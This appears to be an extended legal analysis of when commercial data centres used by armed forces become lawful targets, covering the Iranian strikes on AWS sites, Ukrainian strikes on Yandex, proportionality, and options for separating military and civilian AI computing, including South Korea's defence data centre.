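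No public evidence shows that any armed force was using the Amazon data centres that Iran hit. According to Haranas, the Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military. Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in helping the enemy's military and intelligence work, in the translation that Just Security quotes.

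The meaning of Iran's stated reason depends on how the verb is translated. If Iran bombed the building to "identify" its role, it didn't yet know what the role was. If "highlight" is a better translation, Iran was claiming to know the role already and wanted others to notice it. That claim could still be false, but it is the kind of claim the law requires an attacker to be able to make.

Military use of the sites is possible. The US Defense Department normally keeps its data under American jurisdiction, so it probably wasn't storing secret files in a commercial building in Dubai or Bahrain. Running an AI model there is more plausible, because distance slows its answers and armies want computing power near the fighting. Just Security makes both points but found no report that the United States or anyone else was doing either. An army would be unlikely to announce such use, so the lack of public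 evidence is a reason to doubt it but doesn't prove that the sites were purely civilian.

### Use, purpose and supply contracts

The law of armed conflict classes every object as either a military objective or a civilian object. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective as an object whose nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action. Destroying, capturing or disabling the object must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Schmitt (2026) emphasises in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that an object must meet both conditions. An object that fails either one is civilian and may not be attacked.

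Iran, Israel and the United States haven't joined this treaty, but the same definition binds them as customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. Russia and Ukraine have both joined, according to *Where the Environment Sits*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. The rules apply equally to the country that started a war and the country defending itself.

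Whether a data centre is a military objective usually depends on its current use or its purpose, meaning what its users intend to do there later. Unlike a tank, it isn't a military objective by nature, but it might become one through its location if it stands inside a secure military area and supports the forces there.

A supply contract doesn't answer either question. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but its contract doesn't show what any particular building is used for. Moffet and Travers put the number of AWS data centres at more than 900, in over 50 countries. If the contract were enough to make a data centre a lawful target, an enemy of the United States could bomb all of them, including those that serve only schools and shops.

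An attacker has to know what the particular data centre it plans to hit is being used for. US forces reportedly used Claude during the war with Iran, and Claude runs largely on Amazon's cloud, so some Amazon data centre was probably helping the US war effort. That doesn't show that a data centre in the UAE was.

A more specific contract could be good evidence of a site's purpose. Moffet and Travers, both of Queen's University Belfast, give the example of a site that a provider has explicitly agreed to use for future military AI. Just Security requires near certainty that the military will use the site, so a clause that merely lets the army rent space there someday shouldn't count.

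The rule against judging a whole company at once also applies outside the cloud business. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, which discusses attacks on a Russian online retailer, describes Schmitt's position that the attacker must assess each target individually, and that a finding about one site doesn't decide the status of the next. Iran's threat of 31 March was contrary to this rule because it named companies rather than buildings.

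### How much must the data centre contribute?

Once it is clear what a data centre does, the next question is whether this makes an "effective contribution" to military action. Storing intelligence, helping staff plan operations or running a military AI system would all qualify. Buzatu cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped US forces identify, locate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. A data centre running those systems would plainly contribute to military action.

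A centre that stores personnel records for civilian park rangers would not qualify, even if the rangers worked for an army agency. Many real cases fall between these examples. Just Security describes the threshold as fairly low, but the sources it cites differ. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* states that the contribution need not be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, requires a close connection between the object and the fighting.

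The difference could matter for data centres that train public models, since the Defense Department wants the newest models almost as soon as they come out. Suppose a company is training its next public model in a data centre in Texas, and everyone expects the army to get a copy. Under the study group's standard, the site probably doesn't contribute to military action, because the company would train the same model without any military customers. The Pentagon's looser wording leaves more room to argue that it does, and an enemy could use the same interpretation to justify attacking American data centres.

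States also disagree about whether property that funds a war, but isn't used to fight it, can lawfully be attacked. The United States accepts some "war-sustaining" objects, such as oil exports that fund an enemy, as lawful targets, but few other states agree. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* describes how Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries revived the argument. An attack on a refinery is easier to justify if the refinery supplies fuel to the army than if its profits only provide tax revenue.

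The same distinction would apply to Yandex. A Yandex data centre that processed orders for military supplies would resemble the refinery that fuels the army. If it only ran a taxi app, the company's taxes might help pay for the war, but on the more widely held view this wouldn't make the building a target. DIESL estimates that only about 5% of Russian public-sector domains depend directly on Yandex, which suggests the Russian state relies on the company less than its size might imply, although a particular site could still do military work.

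### What must the attacker gain?

An attack on a data centre must also offer a "definite" military advantage, which the Defense Department's manual explains as a concrete and perceptible gain. The gain need not be immediate, but a vague hope of weakening the enemy isn't enough.

Under this condition, a data centre doesn't become a target just because a military model was once trained there. Suppose a company trained a targeting model in Dubai last year, and an army now runs copies of it in Virginia. Bombing the Dubai site would destroy expensive machines but leave the army's copies untouched, so the attacker would gain no military advantage. If the army still used the Dubai site to update the model, or planned to retrain it there, the attack would disrupt that work and could offer a real advantage.

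Backups reduce the military advantage of an attack but don't necessarily remove it. If the military data is also stored in two other places, the army loses some capacity and time but not the data. Just Security holds that even this is a definite advantage, though a small one. That is reasonable if moving the work takes days and the army needs it tomorrow, but less convincing if the work moves automatically within seconds, because the attacker would then destroy a building for almost no military gain.

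The advantage must also be military. According to the Lieber Institute's article on Wildberries, Schmitt excludes economic, financial and psychological gains, and the general aim of pressuring an enemy to give up. Scaring foreign investors away from the Gulf's AI industry might help Iran politically, but it wouldn't make an attack lawful. Retaliation alone wouldn't justify Ukraine's strikes on Yandex either, because Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need to show that each site was helping Russian forces.

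Iran's July strikes look especially hard to defend under this part of the test. Amazon had announced in April that its Bahrain region was unavailable, and Tom's Hardware found no sign that the July attacks affected Amazon's services, because customers had already moved. Civilians probably lost less than they had in March, but any military customers probably did too. Iran could argue that it was preventing repairs for a future military purpose, but it would need evidence of that purpose, and a claim to have destroyed "the remnants" of a data centre isn't evidence of it.

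### What if the attacker isn't sure?

When commanders doubt whether a building is a military objective, the prevailing view is that they must treat it as civilian. The Defense Department's manual also adopts this presumption, and allows an attack only if the information available at the time indicates that the building is a military objective.

But a commander doesn't have to be certain. Just Security describes a range from pure speculation to complete certainty, and how much doubt the law tolerates depends on the situation. A commander should consider how valuable the target would be, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how many civilians would suffer if the information were wrong. Good but imperfect evidence might justify attacking a remote building used to direct missiles, but not a data centre that serves a city's hospitals.

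A commander must check whether the enemy uses a data centre before attacking it. Attacking to find out breaks the rule, even if military servers are later found there. The word "identify" in the Iranian statement is so damaging because it suggests that Iran did this. Just Security considers it more likely that Iran attacked because it suspected military use. In that case, whether Iran followed the rule depends on how much evidence it had.

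Cloud computing makes evidence that a data centre is being used for military work hard to get, and that evidence quickly goes out of date. Providers move work between sites, so a data centre correctly reported to be running military work on Monday might be running only civilian work by Wednesday. The attacker can't ask the provider, which might not know where the military work is running either.

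In practice, the presumption should protect most commercial data centres most of the time. But it also gives armed forces an incentive to hide their work among thousands of civilian customers, because this makes it harder for the enemy to attack lawfully. If the enemy finds out or stops caring about the rules, those customers are in danger.

### Two views of the civilian halls

If an attacker has good evidence that an army is using a data centre, and destroying it would offer a definite advantage, the whole building becomes a military objective, even if most of its customers are civilians. The building is a dual-use object, but the law doesn't treat dual use as a separate category.

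That doesn't make every attack lawful. The proportionality rule prohibits an attack when the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must also take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce that harm, such as choosing a different weapon or time of day. Both duties depend on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. The permanent data loss that Amazon announced in September therefore doesn't prove that the March strikes were disproportionate, although an attacker now has less excuse for failing to expect such a loss.

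States disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts of the building counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel say it doesn't, at least when an attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest. On this view the whole building is a military objective, so the attacker doesn't have to weigh damage to its civilian parts against the military advantage of the strike. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* gives the example of Israel's 2021 strike on the Jalaa media building in Gaza. Israel argued that Hamas's use of part of the building made all of it a military objective, so damage to the civilian offices inside didn't have to be weighed.

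The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, says that an attacker must include damage to the civilian parts of a target when judging whether the harm is excessive, and must look for ways to spare those parts. In a data centre, this covers any servers that the attacker can identify as purely civilian.

The US and Israeli view is easier to apply, because an attacker usually can't tell which racks belong to whom, and the damage from a large bomb can't be limited to the military ones. It also avoids rewarding an army for surrounding its servers with civilian ones. But it can lead to extreme results, since an army that rented a single room could remove protection from the property of thousands of companies that didn't know the army was there. The Red Cross view better fits the purpose of the proportionality rule, which is to make attackers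 consider what civilians stand to lose.

### A hypothetical site with 20 halls

In a hypothetical example, a data centre has 20 server halls under one roof. In one, an army runs an AI model that sorts drone footage for its targeting staff. The other 19 serve a group of hospitals, two banks and several hundred shops. Eight technicians work in the building at night, and a food warehouse is next door. The enemy has reliable evidence about the military hall, but its only available missile would probably set the whole building on fire.

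Under both the US and Israeli view and the Red Cross view, the building is a military objective, and the attacker must consider the technicians, the warehouse and any hospital patients who would foreseeably die or be injured because their records disappeared. Only the Red Cross would add the servers in the 19 civilian halls to that list. It would also require the attacker to consider whether a smaller weapon could hit just the military hall, or whether a cyber operation could shut down the army's machines without affecting the others.

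Backups can change the answer, because an attacker gains less if the army's work is backed up, and civilians lose less if the hospitals' systems are. The table gives a likely answer for each combination.

| What is backed up elsewhere | US and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lawful unless the expected deaths, injuries and damage outside the building are excessive. | A hard case, because both the gain and the civilian loss are large. |
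| Only the army's work | Possibly unlawful, because a small gain may not justify the harm to patients and staff. | Probably unlawful, because the attacker gains little and destroys 19 civilian halls. |
| Only the civilian services | Probably lawful, especially if the attacker can avoid harming the technicians. | Possibly lawful, because patients are safe, but the civilian servers still count. |
| Both | Possibly lawful, if the gain is still definite and little harm is likely. | Probably unlawful, because the loss of 19 halls would buy very little. |

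These are judgements, and another lawyer might fill in some boxes differently. Proportionality has no formula, so an attacker can't decide whether an attack is lawful by counting one military hall against 19 civilian ones. If the model in the military hall was guiding an assault on a city that night, destroying it might justify the loss of all the other halls, even on the Red Cross view. If the army was using the model to sort last year's footage, the attack might be excessive on either view.

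The table also depends on the backups surviving. In March, Iran damaged two of the three zones in the UAE, and the damage in Bahrain eventually took a whole region offline. A hospital that had stored its records in a second zone nearby might have lost both copies. An attacker that plans to hit several data centres in one campaign can't excuse the damage to each by counting the others as backups.

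The layout of the site also matters. If the 20 halls were 20 separate buildings on one campus, an attacker could lawfully target only the military building. Some states that treat a single building as one object don't treat a large site that way. A provider could therefore change what an enemy may lawfully destroy by housing its military and civilian customers in separate buildings.

### Do lost services count as harm?

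The proportionality rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to objects, but not inconvenience alone, such as trouble paying for groceries. Just Security applies this to the UAE, where an attacker needn't have considered people's problems with banking apps unless they were likely to lead to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

Physical harm counts even if it is indirect. If an attacker can foresee that a hospital will lose its systems and that patients will die, those deaths belong in the calculation on either view of dual-use buildings. The glucose monitors that failed in Russia show how people outside hospitals could also be harmed. A person with diabetes may depend on a reading that passes through a data centre hundreds of kilometres away. DIESL reports only that the outages affected the monitors, not that anyone was harmed.

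Experts haven't settled whether a system that stops working counts as damage when nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. Suppose an attack leaves a city's courts, tax office and schools without their computer systems for three months, but every computer outside the data centre is intact. A strict reading of "damage" would give this loss little or no weight. That seems wrong to many people who depend on such systems, and it would be odd for the law to give so little weight to much of what a data centre is for. But counting every lost service would also cause problems. Nearly any attack on a power station or telephone exchange interrupts some service, and commanders might dismiss a rule they could never follow.

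Moffet and Travers favour broader protection. They point out that software for electricity, transport and water supplies, including the desalination that Gulf cities depend on, may run in commercial data centres. The law forbids attacks on objects that civilians need to survive, such as food and drinking water, and they suggest that attacking the data centres these supplies depend on might break the same rule. Their argument is persuasive for a site that controls a city's only desalination plant, if the plant can't be run by hand, but it would be harder to extend to a data centre that only handles the water company's bills.

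These effects are difficult to foresee. Providers don't publish lists of which customers run in which building, partly for security, and a service may fail because it relies on another service that the attacker has never heard of. DIESL's data suggest that organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova use Yandex's email and its address system for websites, so an attack near Moscow could disrupt a public office in a country that isn't at war. The law holds attackers responsible only for harm they could reasonably foresee, and each well-reported outage makes it harder for later attackers to claim that they couldn't have foreseen similar harm.

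### Is data an object?

A server is clearly an object that a missile can damage, but lawyers disagree about whether the files on it are objects too. If they are, an attacker must consider the loss of civilian records separately from the loss of the machines. Otherwise, the attacker may have to count only the price of the disks, even if they hold a photograph archive that took a museum 20 years to build.

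The treaties don't make clear whether something intangible can be an "object". The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, refers to attacks on "objects" without defining them, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) points out. Additional Protocol I defines civilian objects only as those that aren't military objectives.

The usual argument against counting data as an object is that the word ordinarily means something you can see and touch, and that the governments that agreed the treaty in 1977 had bridges and houses in mind. The argument for counting it is that modern societies keep their property records, medical histories and savings as data, and a law meant to protect civilians shouldn't let an enemy erase them freely. The Lieber Institute notes that Russian attackers have used more than 15 types of wiper against Ukraine. Wipers are programs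 that destroy data and systems, and they can ruin a public register without physically damaging any computers.

Counting data as an object would also expose some of it to attack. *Scenario 12*, a legal exercise from the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, considers whether military data, essential civilian records and propaganda could each be a military objective. If data is an object, an army's targeting files are probably a lawful target in themselves. Attacking the files might sometimes spare the building, and deleting them can do far less damage to other customers than a missile would. According to Georgia Tech, Ukrainian hackers once destroyed data in a data centre linked to the Russian military.

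The harm also depends on backups. Deleting one of three copies causes little harm, while deleting the only copy may be irreversible. Reports of the Amazon strikes, including Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, show that irreversible loss does happen. Under the narrower view of data, the law would treat these two losses alike if the same number of disks burned. That is a good reason to prefer the broader view, at least for data that people can't replace.

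### Were the strikes war crimes?

Moffet and Travers call Iran's attacks on the Amazon sites likely war crimes. They found no sign of current or planned military use of the sites. If there was no such use, Iran deliberately attacked civilian objects, and the proportionality rule does not apply.

Just Security agrees that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but it doesn't conclude whether they were because too little is public. Its caution seems justified. The legal test depends on what Iranian commanders knew, and they might have had intelligence that they didn't release. To prove a war crime, prosecutors would also have to show that the commanders meant to attack a civilian object, which would be harder if the commanders sincerely believed that US forces were using it. But Iran has published nothing to support such a belief, and the explanation on its state television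 weakens its case further.

Moffet and Travers go further and argue that attacks on data centres are generally unlawful, even when an army is one of the customers. A missile can't hit only the military servers, so they think such an attack risks being indiscriminate, meaning that the attacker doesn't or can't direct it at a specific military objective. They rely partly on the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to cyber operations by legal experts. Under the manual, as they describe it, a cyberattack that damages a mostly civilian data centre to reach some military servers would be indiscriminate if the attacker had a more precise method.

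This part of their case is weaker. The example in the manual concerns an attacker who ignores a better option, and sometimes no better option exists. If the whole building is a military objective, as Just Security and most lawyers accept, a missile aimed at the building is aimed at a specific military objective. The harm to other customers may still make the attack disproportionate, but that depends on the facts.

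Moffet and Travers also compare military use of a civilian data centre to building a munitions factory in a residential area. The comparison supports their demand that states separate military and civilian infrastructure, a duty lawyers call passive precautions. But it doesn't show that the data centre is immune from attack, because a munitions factory among houses is still a military objective. Its neighbours are in danger because an enemy may be allowed to attack it.

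OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, thinks the strikes on Yandex show what armed forces will regard as effective and legitimate strategic targets from now on. He may well be right about how armies will behave, but an attack can be effective because it disrupts the daily life of millions of people, and the law requires commanders to disregard that kind of advantage.

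Repeated attacks could still change the law, because customary rules develop from what states do and what they accept as lawful. If governments bomb data centres and few others object, the presumption that these buildings are civilian may become much weaker. Moffet and Travers share this worry and note that on 2 March Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement". They found too little information to judge the strikes on data centres in Tehran. The United States and Israel would be in a stronger position to condemn Iran's attacks if they explained what military purpose those buildings served.

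## What would it take to keep military and civilian AI apart?

When a data centre serves both an army and civilians, the defending state has duties as well as the attacker. It must do what it feasibly can to protect its civilians from enemy attacks, and lawyers call these steps passive precautions. *Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) describes the most basic one as putting military installations away from civilians.

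### What the law asks of the defender

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires states to move civilians and their property away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take any other precautions their civilians need. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) explains that the article applies "to the maximum extent feasible". A similar customary rule binds states that haven't joined the treaty, including the United States and Israel. Just Security notes that the *Tallinn Manual* extends these duties to computers, so states should separate, compartmentalise or otherwise shield civilian data and systems.

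A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, and a state may consider the success of its military operations when judging this, which gives armies considerable discretion. Israel, for example, argues that large technology companies offer computing power and storage that state-owned data centres alone couldn't provide. If that is true, moving everything to government buildings might not be feasible. But the argument has to hold for each kind of work, and it seems unlikely that every military program needs the newest commercial chips.

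It is less clear whether the duty applies before a war. The customary rule addresses "the parties to the conflict", which suggests that it applies only once fighting begins, but by then it is too late to move a large data centre. Grigaitė, writing on the Red Cross's law and policy blog in August 2026, argues that the principle of precaution can require action in peacetime, including when a government chooses a site.

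Her example is a training area that Lithuania plans near its borders with Poland and Belarus. The armed forces compared seven sites and chose one that reportedly contains 12 houses and one commercial building. The defence ministry's explanation gave no figures for the population around the site or its distance from power, water and medical facilities. The law sets no minimum distance, so Grigaitė thinks planners should consider how many people live nearby and which weapons an enemy would probably use. Her interpretation goes somewhat beyond the wording of the rule, but without it the duty would have little effect on buildings, which take years to plan and are hard to move. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) also stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres may determine the later risk to civilians.

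Renting servers abroad complicates the duty further. The rule covers civilians and civilian objects under a state's control, and a shop in Dubai is under the control of the UAE, not of a foreign army that rents servers in the same building. The UAE would have to protect the shop from a danger it might not know about. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation, and whether the host state, the state that benefits or the provider should take the necessary measures. If any of them failed to act, the enemy would still be bound by its own duties when it attacks.

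### The options

Just Security describes three precautions for data centres. A state can stay out of sites that serve civilians, isolate its own equipment, or at least avoid sharing with the most important civilian services. These measures apply to buildings and machines, so they don't address flaws in a shared model. The table adds two options for the model itself.

| Option | What it reduces | What it leaves | Main costs |
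|---|---|---|---|
| Separate military data centres | Civilian losses in an attack, and leaks through shared hardware | Flaws in the model, disloyal staff, mistakes in connecting networks | Billions of dollars for a large site, years of construction, a separate supply of chips |
| Movable military units | The same, if they stand far enough from civilian buildings | Flaws in the model, and danger to the technicians | Limited computing power |
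| Compartments in a shared site | Leaks between customers | An attack on the building | Some unused capacity and extra staff |
| Sites without banks or hospitals | The worst civilian effects of an attack | The attack itself, leaks, flaws in the model | Little money, but less freedom to move work between sites |
| A separate copy of a public model | Outages and data leaks in the public service | Every flaw in the original weights | Extra chips, and delay in installing new versions |
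| A separately trained model | Flaws that come from the public model | Attacks on the building, and planted data from the public web | Repeated training, and probably a weaker model |

None of these options helps a provider notice misuse, and most make it harder. A state that moves its AI out of commercial data centres would need its own inspectors to do what a provider's filters and staff might otherwise do.

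### South Korea's military data centre

South Korea is the usual example of separation. Its Defense Integrated Data Center, which the defence ministry runs directly, holds more than a thousand systems from the ministry and the three armed services. These systems used to be in scattered military computer centres, according to Rough (2025) in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*. Just Security and Buzatu recommend the centre as a model because an attack on it shouldn't destroy a bank's servers.

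South Korea keeps its military network separate from the internet, but this didn't keep the military's secrets safe. In September 2016 hackers got into the military's data centre. Business Insider reported that one computer was connected to both the military network and the internet, which Rhee Cheol-hee, a lawmaker from the ruling party, called "a ridiculous mistake". In May 2017 investigators at the defence ministry blamed North Korea for the hack, which North Korea denies.

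The ministry's first account was much too optimistic. According to the Arab Times, it said in December 2016 that malware had infected 3,200 computers, 700 of them linked to the internal network. Military investigators said nobody had stolen the information on the centre's server, the paper reported. Ten months later, Rhee cited unnamed defence officials who put the loss at 235 gigabytes of military documents, according to Interaksyon's *North Korea hackers stole South Korea-U.S. plans to wipe out Pyongyang’s leadership* (2017). DW reported that the files included the latest joint plans with the United States for a war with North Korea.

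The evidence for the size of the theft therefore comes mainly from one lawmaker's account, which the ministry declined to discuss. Rough describes all 235 gigabytes as classified, but nobody had established that at the time. According to Rhee, the ministry had identified only about 20% of the material (The Washington Times, 2017). That part included at least 295 classified documents, 226 of them marked secret.

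Just Security dates the breach to 2017, the year the details came out, and says it didn't affect civilian data or services. Protecting these is a real benefit of separation, but the breach wasn't a severe test of it, because the hackers were copying files rather than destroying a building. The breach is better evidence about whether separation prevents leaks. *Analysis of vulnerabilities and Breaches in a network separation environment* (Choe and Lee) cites it among several cases showing that a separate network isn't automatically safe. The owner has to keep checking that the network is still separate, and here a single computer was enough to break the separation.

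Putting everything in one place also creates a new weakness. In September 2025, a fire at a civilian government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, stopped all 709 systems there. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), from South Korea's national AI strategy committee, describes the accident. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries to the basement, away from the computers, when one caught fire. Staff restored 693 systems on site by mid-November and the rest at another centre by 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The Defense Integrated Data Center wasn't involved, but a missile could do the same to any site that holds most of a country's military systems without adequate backups elsewhere.

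Separate buildings don't guarantee separate models either. *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korean technology companies now want to sell their own models to the armed forces. *‘Defense AX’ Combines Closed Networks and Security* (Shin, 2026) describes a proposal from the internet company Naver that includes data centres built for defence. South Korea could end up with closed networks, military data centres and less reliance on foreign AI, while its soldiers still used models closely related to those Naver sells to businesses.

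### Smaller degrees of separation

Amazon makes modular data centres for the US Defense Department, self-contained units that the military can take to places with little infrastructure. If an army puts one on a remote base, an enemy can attack it without hitting civilian servers. If the unit stands in the car park of a commercial data centre, a large enough bomb would damage both. Just Security does not establish whether the Amazon sites that Iran hit had any such units.

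Movable units suit work that has to happen near the fighting, such as running a trained model on drone footage. They are much less suited to training a large model, which needs far more chips. Civilian engineers may also have to maintain the units. UNIDIR expects that technology companies' staff may increasingly work in or near combat, where they could be hurt and an enemy might claim they had lost their protection as civilians by taking part in the fighting.

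Where full separation isn't feasible, Buzatu wants armed forces to strictly compartmentalise their data and models, the systems that run the models, and the software that decides where each job runs. This would deal with many of the leaks that researchers have found between cloud customers, but a locked cage or reserved servers wouldn't stop a fire. On the US and Israeli view of dual-use buildings, an attacker still wouldn't have to spare the civilian servers next door. On the Red Cross view, compartmentalising might help, but only if the attacker knew where the military compartment was and had a weapon precise enough to hit it alone.

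*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises providers to label military work or send it through separate equipment. But it accepts that this may not be feasible for many firms at present, particularly when a government buys the same commercial product as everyone else. The paper was written by lawyers at Mayer Brown, a firm that advises companies on such risks, and they have little reason to exaggerate how hard their own advice is to follow.

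The easiest precaution is to keep military work away from sites that serve hospitals and banks. This protects people from the worst consequences of an attack, but it could put the shops and small firms that still share a site with military work in more danger of a lawful attack. Under the proportionality rule, an attacker who expects no patients to die needs less military advantage to justify bombing the site. Providers would also have to stop automatic systems from moving a hospital's records to a site that hosts military work during an outage, when moving them quickly matters most.

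### Separate copies and separate models

A military copy of a public model on its own network would keep working if the consumer service failed, but it would still have the public model's weaknesses. Khlaaf and colleagues argue for insulating military AI from commercial models to address this problem, but military buyers are moving toward commercial models.

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to consumers and the Defense Department on the same day, 19 May 2026. Joshua Marcuse, director of defence strategy at Google's public sector business, called this unprecedented in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). He expects such releases to become normal and thinks they should make companies reconsider splitting their products into commercial and government versions. Same-day release benefits soldiers who have been using last year's model, but it also removes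 the short delay in which civilian use might have revealed a serious fault.

A sensible compromise would be to give office staff a new model at once and make targeting teams wait a few months. The delay would cost less than training a separate model and would catch some common faults, though probably not a flaw hidden for military users.

### Can government data centres meet the demand?

Marcuse's essay also makes the main case against separate buildings. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the essay in August 2026 but takes no institutional position on policy. He argues that defence and national security need far more AI computing than the government could supply even in optimistic scenarios. He calls clinging to older government-only clouds "tantamount to self-sabotage" and wants the department to develop secure ways of using ordinary commercial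 infrastructure.

He also argues that the armed forces now compete with the rest of the country for chips, electricity and data-centre space. If they insist on their own buildings, some of those chips may sit idle when military demand is low, whereas civilian customers could use them in a shared site.

Google would profit if the department took this advice. Marcuse gives no figures for future demand or supply, and the usage he cites doesn't establish a shortage. GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users had processed about 11 million documents in roughly six months, about six or seven each. Document counts are a crude measure of demand for computing, because an AI agent can use a great deal of it on one long file. Better evidence of a shortage comes from elsewhere, including the department's own complaint about a computing bottleneck and the intelligence agencies' lack of the chips they needed for new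 versions of ChatGPT. Marcuse is probably right that government sites can't meet all the demand soon.

In an article the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace published in March, Buzatu wants states to stop using large commercial clouds by default for sensitive military AI and intelligence work when the same buildings support important civilian services. Running a model that ranks targets makes a data centre a military objective, while running an office chatbot hardly does. The department could therefore move only its targeting and intelligence work into separate buildings and leave much of its office work where it is.

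Nobody outside the government knows how demand divides between military and civilian use, so it is hard to say what separating them would cost. Separation also assumes an enemy that follows the law. After the strikes in March, an Iranian news agency listed about 30 sites linked to American companies as targets, according to SMEX, a digital rights group that works in the Middle East. An enemy that chooses targets by their company ties won't spare a building because it runs only civilian programs.

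### Protecting the army or protecting its neighbours

Marcuse claims that using commercial infrastructure is "orders of magnitude more resilient" than relying on government clouds alone, because an enemy can easily target government sites. Herzinger (2026) makes the same case in more detail in *Gathering Clouds*, and discloses that he works for Microsoft, which would benefit. He argues that a single national data centre is a fixed target however well a state defends it, and that keeping all data at home raises costs and makes the data less likely to survive. He recommends spreading work over many sites and countries and using encryption to keep control of it.

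Herzinger reports that the Defense Department's solicitation for its next cloud contract already requires each provider to have data centres at least 400 miles (about 640 kilometres) apart, on separate power grids. AWS's zones in the UAE, two of which Iran damaged, are much closer together. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) also calls for governments to make dispersal a priority.

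But dispersal mainly protects the military's work, and it can put civilians who use the same data centres at greater risk. An army that uses ten commercial data centres instead of one is harder to defeat, but it may give an enemy reason to attack ten buildings that also serve civilian customers. Backups might not protect those buildings, since UNIDIR, like Just Security, holds that an attack can offer a definite military advantage even when copies exist elsewhere. UNIDIR also warns that if military work runs in neutral countries, an enemy may feel compelled to attack there, which could spread the war.

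A state could avoid this by spreading its most sensitive work over several dedicated sites, each far from towns and from the others. That would be the safest arrangement for both the army and civilians, but also the most expensive. Commercial data centre operators, the clients of Hickey and colleagues, wouldn't bear the risk, but taxpayers would have to pay for buildings that might be half empty in peacetime.

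In March 2026 the US Army conditionally chose two companies to build large commercial data centres on its bases, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). One would cover about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) adds that the other would be at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, that the leases last 50 years, and that the companies expect to invest billions of dollars in each project.

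This could give the armed forces more computing power without the government paying for construction, and move military work away from city data centres. But if the companies also rented space to ordinary businesses, they would be bringing civilian property onto a military base, the reverse of what Article 58 calls for. The danger is small for now because few enemies could reach Texas. The US Military Academy's Modern War Institute similarly notes that data centres inside large countries get some protection from their location. Distance may not protect the base for 50 years, though, because the range of cheap drones has grown quickly.

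### Would it help to mark military sites?

Attackers often can't tell which data centres do military work. As one remedy, Hickey and colleagues suggest that companies publicise the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack would cause. A commander who had received such a warning couldn't easily claim afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable.

The Red Cross is developing a digital version of its emblem, a secure marker that computers can read. It would identify the systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organisations as legally protected. An internet standards group began work on it in July 2025, and the Red Cross announced a prototype a year later. Hickey and colleagues doubt that it will solve the problem of shared infrastructure. It could help a military hacker recognise a hospital's server and leave it alone, but a missile that destroyed the building would still destroy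 the server.

Marking the military sites themselves would be more useful to civilians, but states have a reason to refuse, because the marks would give the enemy a list of targets. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but an army still wants to hide which of them it uses.

Declaring only the civilian sites can reveal almost as much. If a provider has 20 data centres in a country and declares 17 of them free of military work, an enemy will look closely at the other three. The declaration would also need to stay true. If an army quietly moved a job into a declared site during an emergency, it would endanger the site's neighbours and give the enemy a reason to distrust every other declaration.

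A narrower promise might work better. A state could name a few data centres that serve hospitals, water supplies and emergency services, promise never to use them for military work, and let an independent body inspect them. This would reveal little about where the military work was, because most sites would remain undeclared. Inspectors would need the provider's records of where jobs run, which companies would dislike sharing, and the promise would not deter an enemy that wanted to hurt civilians. It would still protect civilians from an enemy that was trying to follow the law but didn't know which data centres served them.

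### Who could agree on the rules?

SMEX wants data centres to remain off limits to attackers. It calls on governments and companies to keep military and civilian uses firmly apart and to be open about how they do it. Buzatu proposes a process like the one behind the Montreux Document, a 2008 text in which states set out how existing law applies to private military and security companies. Governments, armed forces, companies and civil society would try to agree on how the law applies when military AI runs on private clouds, including what precautions each should take and what records they should keep for auditors.

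The comparison fits in one respect, because cloud companies now do work that armies once did themselves. But the Montreux Document created no new legal duties, and a similar text for cloud services would probably be voluntary too. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are also preparing voluntary guidelines for the industry, and UNIDIR sees a new UN forum on digital security as another place for states and companies to talk. These efforts could at least settle who is responsible for a shared building, which is hard to negotiate once a war has started.

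Contracts could produce results sooner. Buzatu wants states to build precautions into how they buy cloud services, though she warns that contracts shouldn't replace public law. The Defense Department's next cloud contract already specifies how far apart a provider's data centres must be, to keep the military's own work running. The department could also require in that contract that targeting systems run in buildings with no civilian customers.
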